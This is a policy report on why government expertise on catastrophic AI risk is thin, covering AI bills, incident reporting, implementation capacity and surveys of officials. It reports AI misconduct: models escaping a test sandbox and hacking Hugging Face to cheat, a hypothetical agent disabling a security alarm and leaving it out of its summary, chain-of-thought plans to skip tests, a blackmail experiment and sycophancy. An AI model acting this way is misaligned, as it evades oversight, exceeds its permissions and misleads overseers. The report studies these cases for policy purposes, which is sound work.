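# Government expertise on catastrophic AI risk: why it is thin and how it can be built

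## What officials need to know about catastrophic AI risk, and who needs to know it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI contributes to mass death or comparable harm, through misuse, loss of human control or the failure of critical systems. Governments have begun to legislate on it. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws. Elected officials must judge such proposals, and agency employees must carry out the ones that pass, but most of the technical knowledge is outside government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that a handful of companies hold the expertise in advanced AI and that the government is trying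 to catch up.

What an official needs to know about catastrophic AI risk depends on the official's job. A senator voting on a bill needs different knowledge from an engineer testing a model for the Commerce Department, and both could reasonably say they lack the knowledge they need.

### The risk and its main forms

American laws and bills define "catastrophic" with numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 (text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model (in general use, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear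 weapon; commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

These thresholds are far below human extinction, which is what some researchers mean by "catastrophic." An official at a hearing may hear one witness use the word for something like a bad industrial accident and the next use it for extinction, and the evidence for the two differs greatly in quality.

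Misuse is the easiest form of catastrophic AI risk to picture. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It is still unclear how much material obstacles would hinder such a novice. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, since criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, but nobody knows yet whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

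The plainest example of loss of control dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes how the models found unknown software flaws, moved across OpenAI's network to a computer with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face with stolen passwords and more unknown flaws. The models did this to cheat on the test, without human direction. The damage was small (some internal datasets and service credentials), but OpenAI apparently learned of the escape only about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack.

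Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for a much worse situation, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the model the opportunity. Their evidence stops before December 2025, and they judged that the models of that time lacked the capabilities. The July models could break out of a test and pursued their goal by means that nobody at OpenAI intended. The incident did not test whether they could have kept going against people trying to stop them.

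A critical system can fail without malice or a runaway model. In 1991 an error in the timing system of a Patriot missile battery's software, which was not AI, caused the battery to miss an incoming Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran (CNAS 2026). The worry today is that AI agents, which act with little human supervision, could make mistakes in fields such as energy management and finance that cause harm before anyone steps in. An accidental malfunction of this kind seems to fall outside all of SB 53's triggers, so an official who learned the subject from the statute alone could miss the risk.

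Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some think extinction is plausible. Others think the catastrophic risk is overstated, because AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study behind SB 53, also notes this disagreement. An official's level of concern therefore doesn't show how much they know about the risk.

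### The policy options

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious federal bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Together, these bills and the other current proposals use seven main tools.

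Disclosure rules require developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and the government needs staff who can spot false statements and empty plans in those documents. SB 53 takes this route but lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will then depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The objection has force, and having government staff check what companies publish would make disclosure more expensive for the government.

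Incident reporting requires an office that can receive reports, identify the serious ones and pass warnings on. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an event like OpenAI's would have to qualify under another provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a July version of the bill whose definition includes loss of control without mentioning injury. Someone in government has to rule on such cases, and that person needs to understand what the model did.

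Testing before release requires the government to have its own evaluators, computing power and secure access to unreleased models. Josh Hawley's Senate bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme and would fine companies that refuse at least $1 million a day. However, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a clean result can mislead.

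Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. The government must therefore decide what "safe enough" means, apply that standard to each model and defend its refusals. The MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

Outside audits leave much of the checking to private firms, but the government must still license those firms, keep them independent of the companies that pay them, and understand their findings. The July FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private auditor. The auditor would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement is partly political, and officials should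 notice that the bill gives it to a contractor. It is also unclear whether there are enough auditors. California's committee staff proposed delaying an audit requirement until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, whereas the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

Limits on development would cap or slow the making of more powerful models. The government would have to measure what companies do inside their own data centres and verify compliance both at home and abroad, so that foreign rivals do not overtake domestic companies. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that in August 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. *The OpenAI Hack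 Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay on the security expert's blog Schneier on Security, calls pauses, export controls and mandatory kill switches futile. It argues that most such measures stop at the national border and that most do not affect models people run on their own machines. Someone can accept that the danger is real and still reject limits on development for these reasons.

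Emergency powers let the government order a company to restrict or shut down a model. Using them requires officials who can judge within hours or days whether the danger is real. The July FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, with provisional orders lapsing after 45 days and final orders after 90. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then verify compliance through audits, telemetry or on-site inspection. The two proposals are hard to reconcile because the FRONTIER text makes its own procedure the only one by which a federal official may restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The government can also use older powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to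 temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Knowledge of these options goes out of date quickly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws on the same subjects, which lawyers call preemption. By December its sponsors had revised it, and none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. A staff member who had studied only the July version would then have been wrong about one of the main terms of the bargain.

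### Four meanings of "understanding"

The complaint that officials do not understand AI can refer to any of four things, which the July incident helps to tell apart.

- Awareness: the official has heard that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and perhaps that OpenAI's models broke into another company.
- Grasp of the evidence: the official can explain what the incident showed about the models' skills and behaviour, what it left open, and why a good score on a safety test may not settle the matter.
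- Knowledge of the options: the official can say which proposals would have obliged OpenAI to report the incident, to whom, and what a licence would add to an audit.
- Ability to carry out an option: the official's office could write the reporting form, decide whether a given event belongs on it, and act on what arrives.

People do not acquire these kinds of knowledge in a fixed order. A machine-learning researcher may follow the evidence closely without knowing how an agency writes a rule, and a veteran chemical-plant inspector may know exactly how to run a reporting office without having a view on superintelligence. People can also be aware of the risk but believe that somebody else is handling it. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, by the campaigners behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that policymakers they meet in Washington often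 think the companies have their AIs under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix the problem. This is weak evidence of how common the belief is, because it comes from advocates recalling conversations.

Officials can also have knowledge without the power or the will to act on it. Better briefings would make no difference to an official who understands a proposal thoroughly and opposes it, or to one who supports it but has no legal authority or budget to act.

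In the rest of this report, an official is "read in" if they can follow the evidence on AI risk and weigh the options. The phrase comes from classified programmes, where a security clearance alone does not give an official access. Security staff must first confirm that the official needs the information, then brief them on the programme and obtain a signed secrecy agreement. The looser sense used here does not require access to secrets, and most of the evidence on AI risk is public. However, SB 53 restricts companies' reports on the internal use of their models to state personnel with "a specific need to know", and it exempts those reports from the public records law. A legislator can therefore be read in without ever seeing a developer's own assessment of its unreleased models.

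### Who the officials are

The work divides in roughly the same way in Washington and in the state capitals. The state examples below are Californian.

| Role | Federal | State | Main task | Understanding needed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Members of Congress | Members of the Assembly and Senate | Vote, question witnesses | Awareness, knowledge of the options |
| Personal staff | Aides in members' offices | Aides in legislators' offices | Advise one member on many subjects | Knowledge of the options |
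| Committee staff | Staff of House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce | Staff of the Assembly privacy committee | Analyse and amend bills, prepare hearings | Grasp of the evidence, knowledge of the options |
| Political leaders of the executive | Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security, White House advisers | Governor, governor's appointees, elected attorney general | Set priorities, issue orders, bring cases | Grasp of the evidence, knowledge of the options |
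| Career technical staff | Employees of the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments | Employees of the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology | Test, write rules, review reports, inspect | Grasp of the evidence, ability to carry out an option |

Committee staff have more influence than their titles suggest. In California, they worked out the enforcement provisions and audit timetable in a draft of SB 53. Congress can also draw on nonpartisan legislative support agencies such as the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether the auditors are independent of the AI industry.

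Implementing staff are the career employees who turn a statute into rules, tests, forms, inspections and enforcement. Some of them work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Others work in offices that exist mainly for other purposes. Under SB 53, California's emergency-management agency receives reports of AI incidents, and the state's technology department advises each year on whether the legal definition of a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations, still covers the right models. The July FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum standards for developers' safety plans, write the licensing rules for auditors and define which changes to a model count as substantial. The department could not recruit and train a staff from nothing and write good rules in that time, so it would need much of the expertise before the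 bill became law.

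## Why a law depends on the staff who carry it out

Pahlka and Greenway (2025), who write about state capacity (a government's ability to do what its laws and leaders direct), complain that American politicians argue constantly about what government should do and rarely about how it should do it. A hypothetical case shows why the "how" matters for AI. Suppose Congress orders developers of frontier models to report "serious AI incidents" to a new office in the Commerce Department. Months later, a model doing maintenance work for a regional electricity operator triggers a security alarm that blocks its task. The model switches the alarm off, finishes the job and leaves the alarm out of its summary. An engineer at the operator notices two days later, before anyone has lost power.

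### One incident report, from statute to action

The office must first define "serious", and the existing laws it might copy differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The EU's AI Act covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The alarm case involves none of these. The deception clause in California's SB 53 requires no injury, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer. The model in the alarm case deceived the electricity operator, so an office that copied this clause would probably miss the case too. Other countries offer little else to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) checked 105 records on incident reporting and found no rule in 78.

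Whoever drafts the definition of an AI incident needs to know that a model disabling its monitoring is a warning sign, even if no harm results. A definition limited to injuries will miss such warnings, while one that includes every odd output will generate more reports than the office can handle. The drafter also has to decide how to count incidents, because if the same model switches off alarms at forty operators, the office could log that as one incident or forty.

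The form limits what the office can learn. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission identifies the product by its database number, serial or batch number and software version, then asks what went wrong and the likely cause. The OECD's framework covers the setting in more detail, including how autonomously the system worked and whether several systems interacted. In the alarm case, the office would learn very little from the version number. A question about permissions would reveal that the operator had let a maintenance agent control a security alarm, but a form writer who has never worked with AI agents might not think to ask it. If developers have 15 days from "detection", the form must also specify whether that period starts when the operator's engineer notices the problem or when the developer hears about it.

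A law that requires reports needs staff to read them. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports. An AI office would probably receive far fewer reports at first, but it would still need staff who can pick out the urgent ones.

The office would also need to know who ought to be reporting. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that companies use only internally. Regulators need facts about a model to show that the law covers it, but they cannot demand those facts until they have shown that it does. Inexperienced staff may therefore assume that no reports means no problems. They may also listen only to developers. In one study of generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues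 cite, humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The electricity engineer in the example may be the office's best source but has no duty to write to it.

Judging incident reports is harder than collecting them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that, without usage data, no one can tell a more harmful system from a more widely used one. Suppose one model produces 40 reports from 8 million tasks and another produces 10 reports from 500,000 tasks. Staff who rank models by the number of reports would wrongly investigate the first, even though the second has four times as many reports per task (20 per million against 5).

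They must also work out why the model did what it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks whatever stood in the way (a system factor), the operator may have given it more access than it needed (a contextual factor), or the model may have mistaken the alarm for a fault (a cognitive error). The developer would have to retrain the model in the first case, but in the second a warning to operators might be enough. Developers themselves are often unsure of the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused it.

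To choose between such explanations, the office has to ask for more evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs may include the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out while working. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. The researchers who reported that case also found that penalising such reasoning in training can lead a model to hide its bad behaviour. A chain of thought that shows no bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence until the office knows how the developer trained the model, and only someone familiar with that research would think to ask. The logs may no longer exist if nobody required the developer to keep them.

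Finally, the office has to act. It could warn other operators, press the developer for a fix, ask the Secretary of Commerce to restrict the model, or close the case. The same model may switch off an alarm that matters if the office waits too long, but an overreaction may take a useful model away from hospitals and utilities because one customer set the permissions badly. Aviation regulators can draw on long investigations by specialist teams, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that AI incident databases have no comparable investigators.

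Overworked staff also change what a law does without meaning to. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of workers such as teachers, police officers and welfare staff, argued that people with too many cases develop routines to cope, and that these routines become the policy the public gets. An incident office with four analysts and 600 unread reports might start closing every report that mentions no injury. The office would then be ignoring near misses, even though the law Congress passed covers them.

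### Seventy approvals

Every step above also needs agreement from other people. Lawyers clear the definition, budget officials approve the computer system, and other departments comment on the form. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this problem famous in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal project in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration planned to create permanent jobs for minorities by building an aircraft hangar and terminal. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that the project had funding, local leaders seemed supportive and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed "the complexity of joint action", meaning that too many people had to agree and then keep agreeing.

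Pressman and Wildavsky base their argument on the chance that a programme gets every approval it needs. If it needs *n* independent approvals, each with probability *p*, that chance is *p* to the power *n*. They counted 70 approvals in Oakland. At 95% each, the chance of getting all 70 is about 3%, and even at 99% it is about 49%.

Critics challenged these assumptions. In a 1982 reply, Bowen no longer required approvals to be independent and pointed out that officials can ask again after a refusal, package several approvals together, use early approvals to win later ones, or scale the policy down. The table shows how much the first two tactics could help, assuming that a second request has the same chance as the first and that a package of seven approvals is granted or refused as a whole.

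| Chance of each approval | All 70, one try each | All 70, two tries each | Ten packages of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 35% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 60% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% | 90% |

These assumptions are generous because someone who refuses once often has a lasting reason. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further than Bowen and concluded that the original probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The 3% figure is therefore not a forecast for an AI law.

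Even so, persistence and packaging take skill, because someone has to know which objection will come back, whom to call and what can go into the same memo. They also take time. Seventy consecutive approvals at a week each would take 16 months, far longer than the 180 days in the July FRONTIER Act.

### How weak agencies affect what legislators pass

Legislators can foresee these problems and may decide that a law is not worth passing. The political scientists Huber and McCarty modelled that decision mathematically in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*. In their model, policies are points on a line, and the legislature, the president and the bureaucrat each prefer one point. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between that point and the outcome. The bureaucrat aims at a point *a* but gets *a* − ω, where ω is a random error with mean zero, maximum size Ω and variance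 Ω²/6. A large Ω means that the agency often misses its target.

In the simplest case, all three players want the policy at zero, and neither the courts nor anyone else corrects the outcome afterwards. If the legislature keeps a status quo at distance *Q* from zero, its loss is *Q*². If it passes a new law, its average loss is Ω²/6, where Ω is the agency's maximum error in carrying out the law. So the legislature acts only if *Q*² is larger than Ω²/6. With a maximum error of 6, it accepts any status quo within about 2.4 units of what it wants. Better staff who halve the maximum error also halve that distance, to about 1.2 units. Huber and McCarty call this the efficiency effect. Because of it, a legislature can leave a bad situation alone even when everyone agrees on the goal.

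Large errors also give bureaucrats less reason to obey the law when they want something different from the politicians. The law sets a permitted range, and a bureaucrat whose results fall outside it may be caught and punished. Politicians see the results but not the effort behind them. A capable agency can stay within the range by trying, so it has good reason to try. An agency with large errors may land outside the range however hard it tries, so obeying protects it less, and it drifts towards its own preference. For example, a testing office might have to block models above a certain level of risk but be able to measure risk only to within a factor of ten. Its staff could follow their own hunches about the companies without looking much worse. Knowing this, legislators have to write looser laws, which are less useful to them, or pass nothing.

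Huber and McCarty's model implies that politicians should want able officials, even those whose politics they dislike. They offer some historical support. In the decade before the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with a professional civil service, Congress made an average of about 240 changes to federal law per two-year term. That rose to about 340 in the following decade and to more than 1,300 by around 1920, when the civil-service rules covered 80% of federal workers. They don't treat this as proof that the reform caused the increase, and much else changed in those years. Their model assumes that politicians and bureaucrats know equally well which policies work, which is a poor description of AI policy.

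*Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) concludes that politicians in places with weak bureaucracies can be trapped, because they have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy. The US government as a whole is not weak in that sense, but its AI offices could be in a similar position if legislators wait for them to have expert staff before giving them serious work, yet won't pay for those staff until the offices have that work.

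### Dependence on the companies

Staff who cannot judge a report will ask someone who can, and many of those people work for AI developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. In the alarm case, the office would probably call the developer, whose engineers might explain that the operator set the permissions wrongly. They may well be right, but the developer has a reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that its training taught the model to remove obstacles, and the office has no way to check which is true.

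After fifty such calls, the staff will have learned from the companies which faults are routine, which tests are reasonable and what a fix should cost. They may come to see the whole subject as the companies do, even if no one offers them a bribe or a job. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that this can happen without corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms' expertise, and gives this as one reason to oppose a centralised AI regulator. It is at least as good a reason to hire regulators who can check what the firms tell them. Private auditors would also depend on the developers for much of their information.

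Scholars disagree about when this counts as regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in Wallach's review of their book, require that industry intentionally and repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By that definition, believing a sincere engineer is not capture, however wrong the engineer is. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies propose. Under that test, a new AI office might be presumed captured merely because nobody but the companies had sent it a workable proposal. A more useful sign would be whether the office ever overrules a developer because of evidence from other sources.

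### Is the problem knowledge or will?

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk think expertise is the wrong thing to focus on, because governments could write useful AI rules now but are unwilling to. Some add that machine-learning engineers tend to favour regulation less than other people do, so a government that hired more of them might regulate less. The objection is strong at the federal level, because nobody can implement a bill that Congress refuses to pass. It is weaker in California, New York and Illinois, where legislatures have already acted.

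The Oakland project also counts against this view, because the people involved had money and goodwill and still got almost nowhere. If Huber and McCarty are right, will partly depends on capacity. A senator might vote against licensing because they expect the Commerce Department to do it badly, and the vote would look like simple unwillingness. Capacity also depends on will, since a leader who dislikes a law can leave its office unstaffed. Bednar (2025) argues in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* that a president needs both control of an agency and an expert team inside it to make policy. A shortage of either can leave an office idle.

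The records of a single case would often show whether will, knowledge or authority was missing. If the incident office read the alarm report, recommended a warning to other operators and was overruled for political reasons, the problem was a lack of will. If nobody in the office saw why the report mattered, the problem was a lack of knowledge. If the staff understood the report but the statute gave them no power to issue a warning, they lacked authority. In hiring records, posts that stay vacant although the office has money, permission to hire and qualified applicants point to a lack of will, while a search that finds nobody qualified points to a shortage of skills or to poor pay.

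For legislators, the best evidence would come from an experiment that briefed a randomly chosen group of them and compared their votes and questions with those of the rest. A difference would suggest that lack of knowledge had been part of the problem. If the groups did not differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because the briefing might have been bad. Asking opponents of a bill to explain its terms would also help, since someone who describes the bill accurately and still votes no probably disagrees with it.

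Comparisons between agencies can also help, but they are easy to misread. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) looked at how federal agencies responded to a White House memo on managing their own high-impact uses of AI. The Department of Homeland Security had set up central oversight and internal reviews, while the small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency was still developing its procedures. Langevin attributes such differences mainly to staff and resources. But Homeland Security also uses AI in far more sensitive work, so its leaders had more reason to care about oversight. Tracking one agency before and after it gained expert staff, under the same leaders and instructions, would better separate the two explanations.

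## Surveys and public statements: what officials know and believe

Nobody seems to have tested a representative sample of American officials on what they know about catastrophic AI risk. The closest substitutes are a survey of national security specialists, a computer-assisted analysis of public statements by members of Congress, and some smaller or older polls of aides, state legislators and local officials. Nearly all of these measure what people believe or how well informed they feel, and many of the questions are about AI in general rather than catastrophic risk.

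### National security specialists

The most detailed survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 practitioners more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the practitioners, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

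Respondents' median best guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038, although 20 respondents said this would never happen.

The median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. A quarter of respondents said 15% or less, and a quarter said 75% or more. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), instead reported that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. But a median of 33% means that half the respondents gave 33% or less, and anyone who gave exactly 33% thought it twice as likely that humans would keep control. The answers also do not support Tkeshelashvili's claim at the launch event, covered in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually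 Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years.

Respondents gave much lower odds for mass death. Only 26% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who gives loss of control a 33% chance and such a catastrophe less than 10% must think that losing control would usually not kill that many people by then. That view is coherent because, for example, people could gradually cede agency to AI without anyone dying, and 39% of respondents ranked this among their top three threats. But some respondents may never have compared their two answers.

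IST's headline result was that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the benefits of AI leadership. The figure covers only the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions. The percentages imply that 25 of them placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61% is therefore 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample. The 9 whose answers fell in the same range could have been slightly above or below their own limit, so only 25 of the 56, fewer than half, definitely thought the risk was too high. The result also leaves out the 24% of those answering the question about acceptable risk who said they were too uncertain to name a level.

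The survey's open answers are its most relevant part for government expertise. Many respondents wrote that agencies cannot assess AI themselves and so rely on vendors. They mentioned a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", and one complained that policymakers are badly placed to separate hype from technical reality. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others blamed years of under-investment in testing, or pointed out that the government has no process for acting on a warning sign that humans are losing control of a system.

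These comments are useful because they come from people who have seen the problem at work. However, IST assumed there was a gap in the national security community's understanding of AI when it asked them to name the most significant one. The researchers also mostly used words such as "many" and "several" to describe how common each complaint was, so it is hard to tell whether a vivid complaint was also widespread.

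The sample limits what anyone can conclude about officials in general. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. As the researchers acknowledge, this probably over-represents people who already think AI is important. Of the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. Only 9% of those with government experience, or about nine people, had worked in the Commerce Department, where all three leading federal bills would put the new regulator. The sample size could not guard against bias in either direction, although the survey's foreword suggests it did. Inviting a thousand people from the same networks would have produced the same slant with smaller error margins.

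The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy group, funded the survey. FLI also runs the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. FLI therefore has an interest in results that show alarm. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys. The funding is a better reason to examine whom IST invited and how it phrased the questions than to suspect that anyone altered the numbers.

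The numbers are also less precise than they look. Respondents were asked for an early, a central and a late estimate of each predicted date, and 19 of them put the three in an impossible order. Two had reversed the labels, but the researchers had to drop the early and late estimates of the other 17. People confused by this format may still understand AI well, but their probabilities deserve less weight.

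### Members of Congress and their aides

In January 2026 an independent analyst had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and how much they saw AI as a contest with China.

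By this method, about 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. The published list has 21 names, ten of them Republicans, and the analyst described seven of the 21 as concerned only or mainly about losing a race to China. Belief in AGI showed no obvious partisan split, but the members most concerned about human extinction were mostly Democrats. Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

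The list contains doubtful entries and has gaps. The quotation beside Rep. Eric Burlison's name is a prediction that AI will be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could believe while thinking AGI is fantasy. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue about a House hearing in mid-2025, mentions seven members who raised risks from advanced AI or ways to limit them. Only three of them are on the list. One of the missing members, Rep. Neal Dunn, brought up an experiment in which Claude blackmailed its developers.

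Automated scoring is noisy, as the analyst admits, and errors distort the count most when the belief is rare. Suppose 20 of the roughly 380 members with usable quotes take AGI seriously. If GPT-4o wrongly picks out 5% of the other 360, it adds 18 false names, and nearly half the resulting list is wrong. GPT-4o's instructions also reserved the highest scores on existential concern for people who think AI endangers humanity and not only the United States. A member whose main fear was an AI-assisted biological attack on an American city could therefore score low, although that is a catastrophic AI risk.

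The 151 silent members are not necessarily ignorant. Some may sit on no committee that deals with AI, leave the subject to an aide, or think it would win them no votes. Others may learn about it in private, for instance through briefings from the advocacy group ControlAI. Claude may also have missed some members' statements. Silence is better evidence that a member does not treat AI as a priority, though still weak evidence.

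Talking about AI also doesn't show that a member of Congress understands catastrophic risk. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which one member worried about federal employees giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-generated pornography, and a third about military AI refusing to take lethal action on moral grounds. A count of members who are "worried about AI" would group all three with a member worried about engineered pandemics.

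The analyst also noticed that Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, three of the members strongest on AI safety, have technical training, and concluded that people who know the technology fear it. Three people are too few to establish that. Interest could also have come before training, since Beyer went back to university in his seventies to study machine learning.

HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86% of the congressional aides who responded to the Capitol Pulse survey series thought government should be the first to regulate AI. This figure averages 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides, so it is the overall share only if equal numbers from each party responded. It also reports that 57% favoured a mix of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. Neither answer shows whether an aide knows how regulatory tools such as licences and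 audits differ.

### State and local officials

Ohio's 132 state legislators received an anonymous six-question poll on AI on 2 March 2026, and 40 replied. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. Among Democratic respondents, 73% wanted federal regulation, 7% wanted state regulation and 20% were undecided. Among Republican respondents, 40% wanted state regulation, 28% wanted federal regulation, 8% wanted none and 24% were undecided.

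These percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans responding. In that case, ten Republicans chose state regulation and seven chose federal, and the Republican preference would have reversed if two of those ten had chosen federal instead. The undecided replies are also ambiguous, because they could come from legislators who have never thought about AI regulation or from legislators who have studied the arguments for preemption without reaching a conclusion. Axios does not report any survey question about catastrophic risk.

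Larger surveys of local officials exist, but they are now old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. CivicPulse, a nonprofit polling group, drew the samples at random, which makes them more representative than IST's, although officials could still decline to answer.

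Slightly over half said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI (the paper gives both 52% and 54%), while 30% said they would. Most had little reason to prepare, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The questions mainly covered everyday effects such as jobs, surveillance and misinformation. The question closest to catastrophic risk was about war between great powers. 56% expected AI to make such a war more likely by 2050, and 24% did not know.

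OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in what officials expected AI to do through 2050, or in their support for specific policies. Perhaps ChatGPT made regulation seem more urgent without changing how officials saw the risks. The two surveys had different respondents, so they cannot show that any individual official changed their mind. Hatz and colleagues also warn against assuming that state and federal officials think alike.

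### After the July incidents

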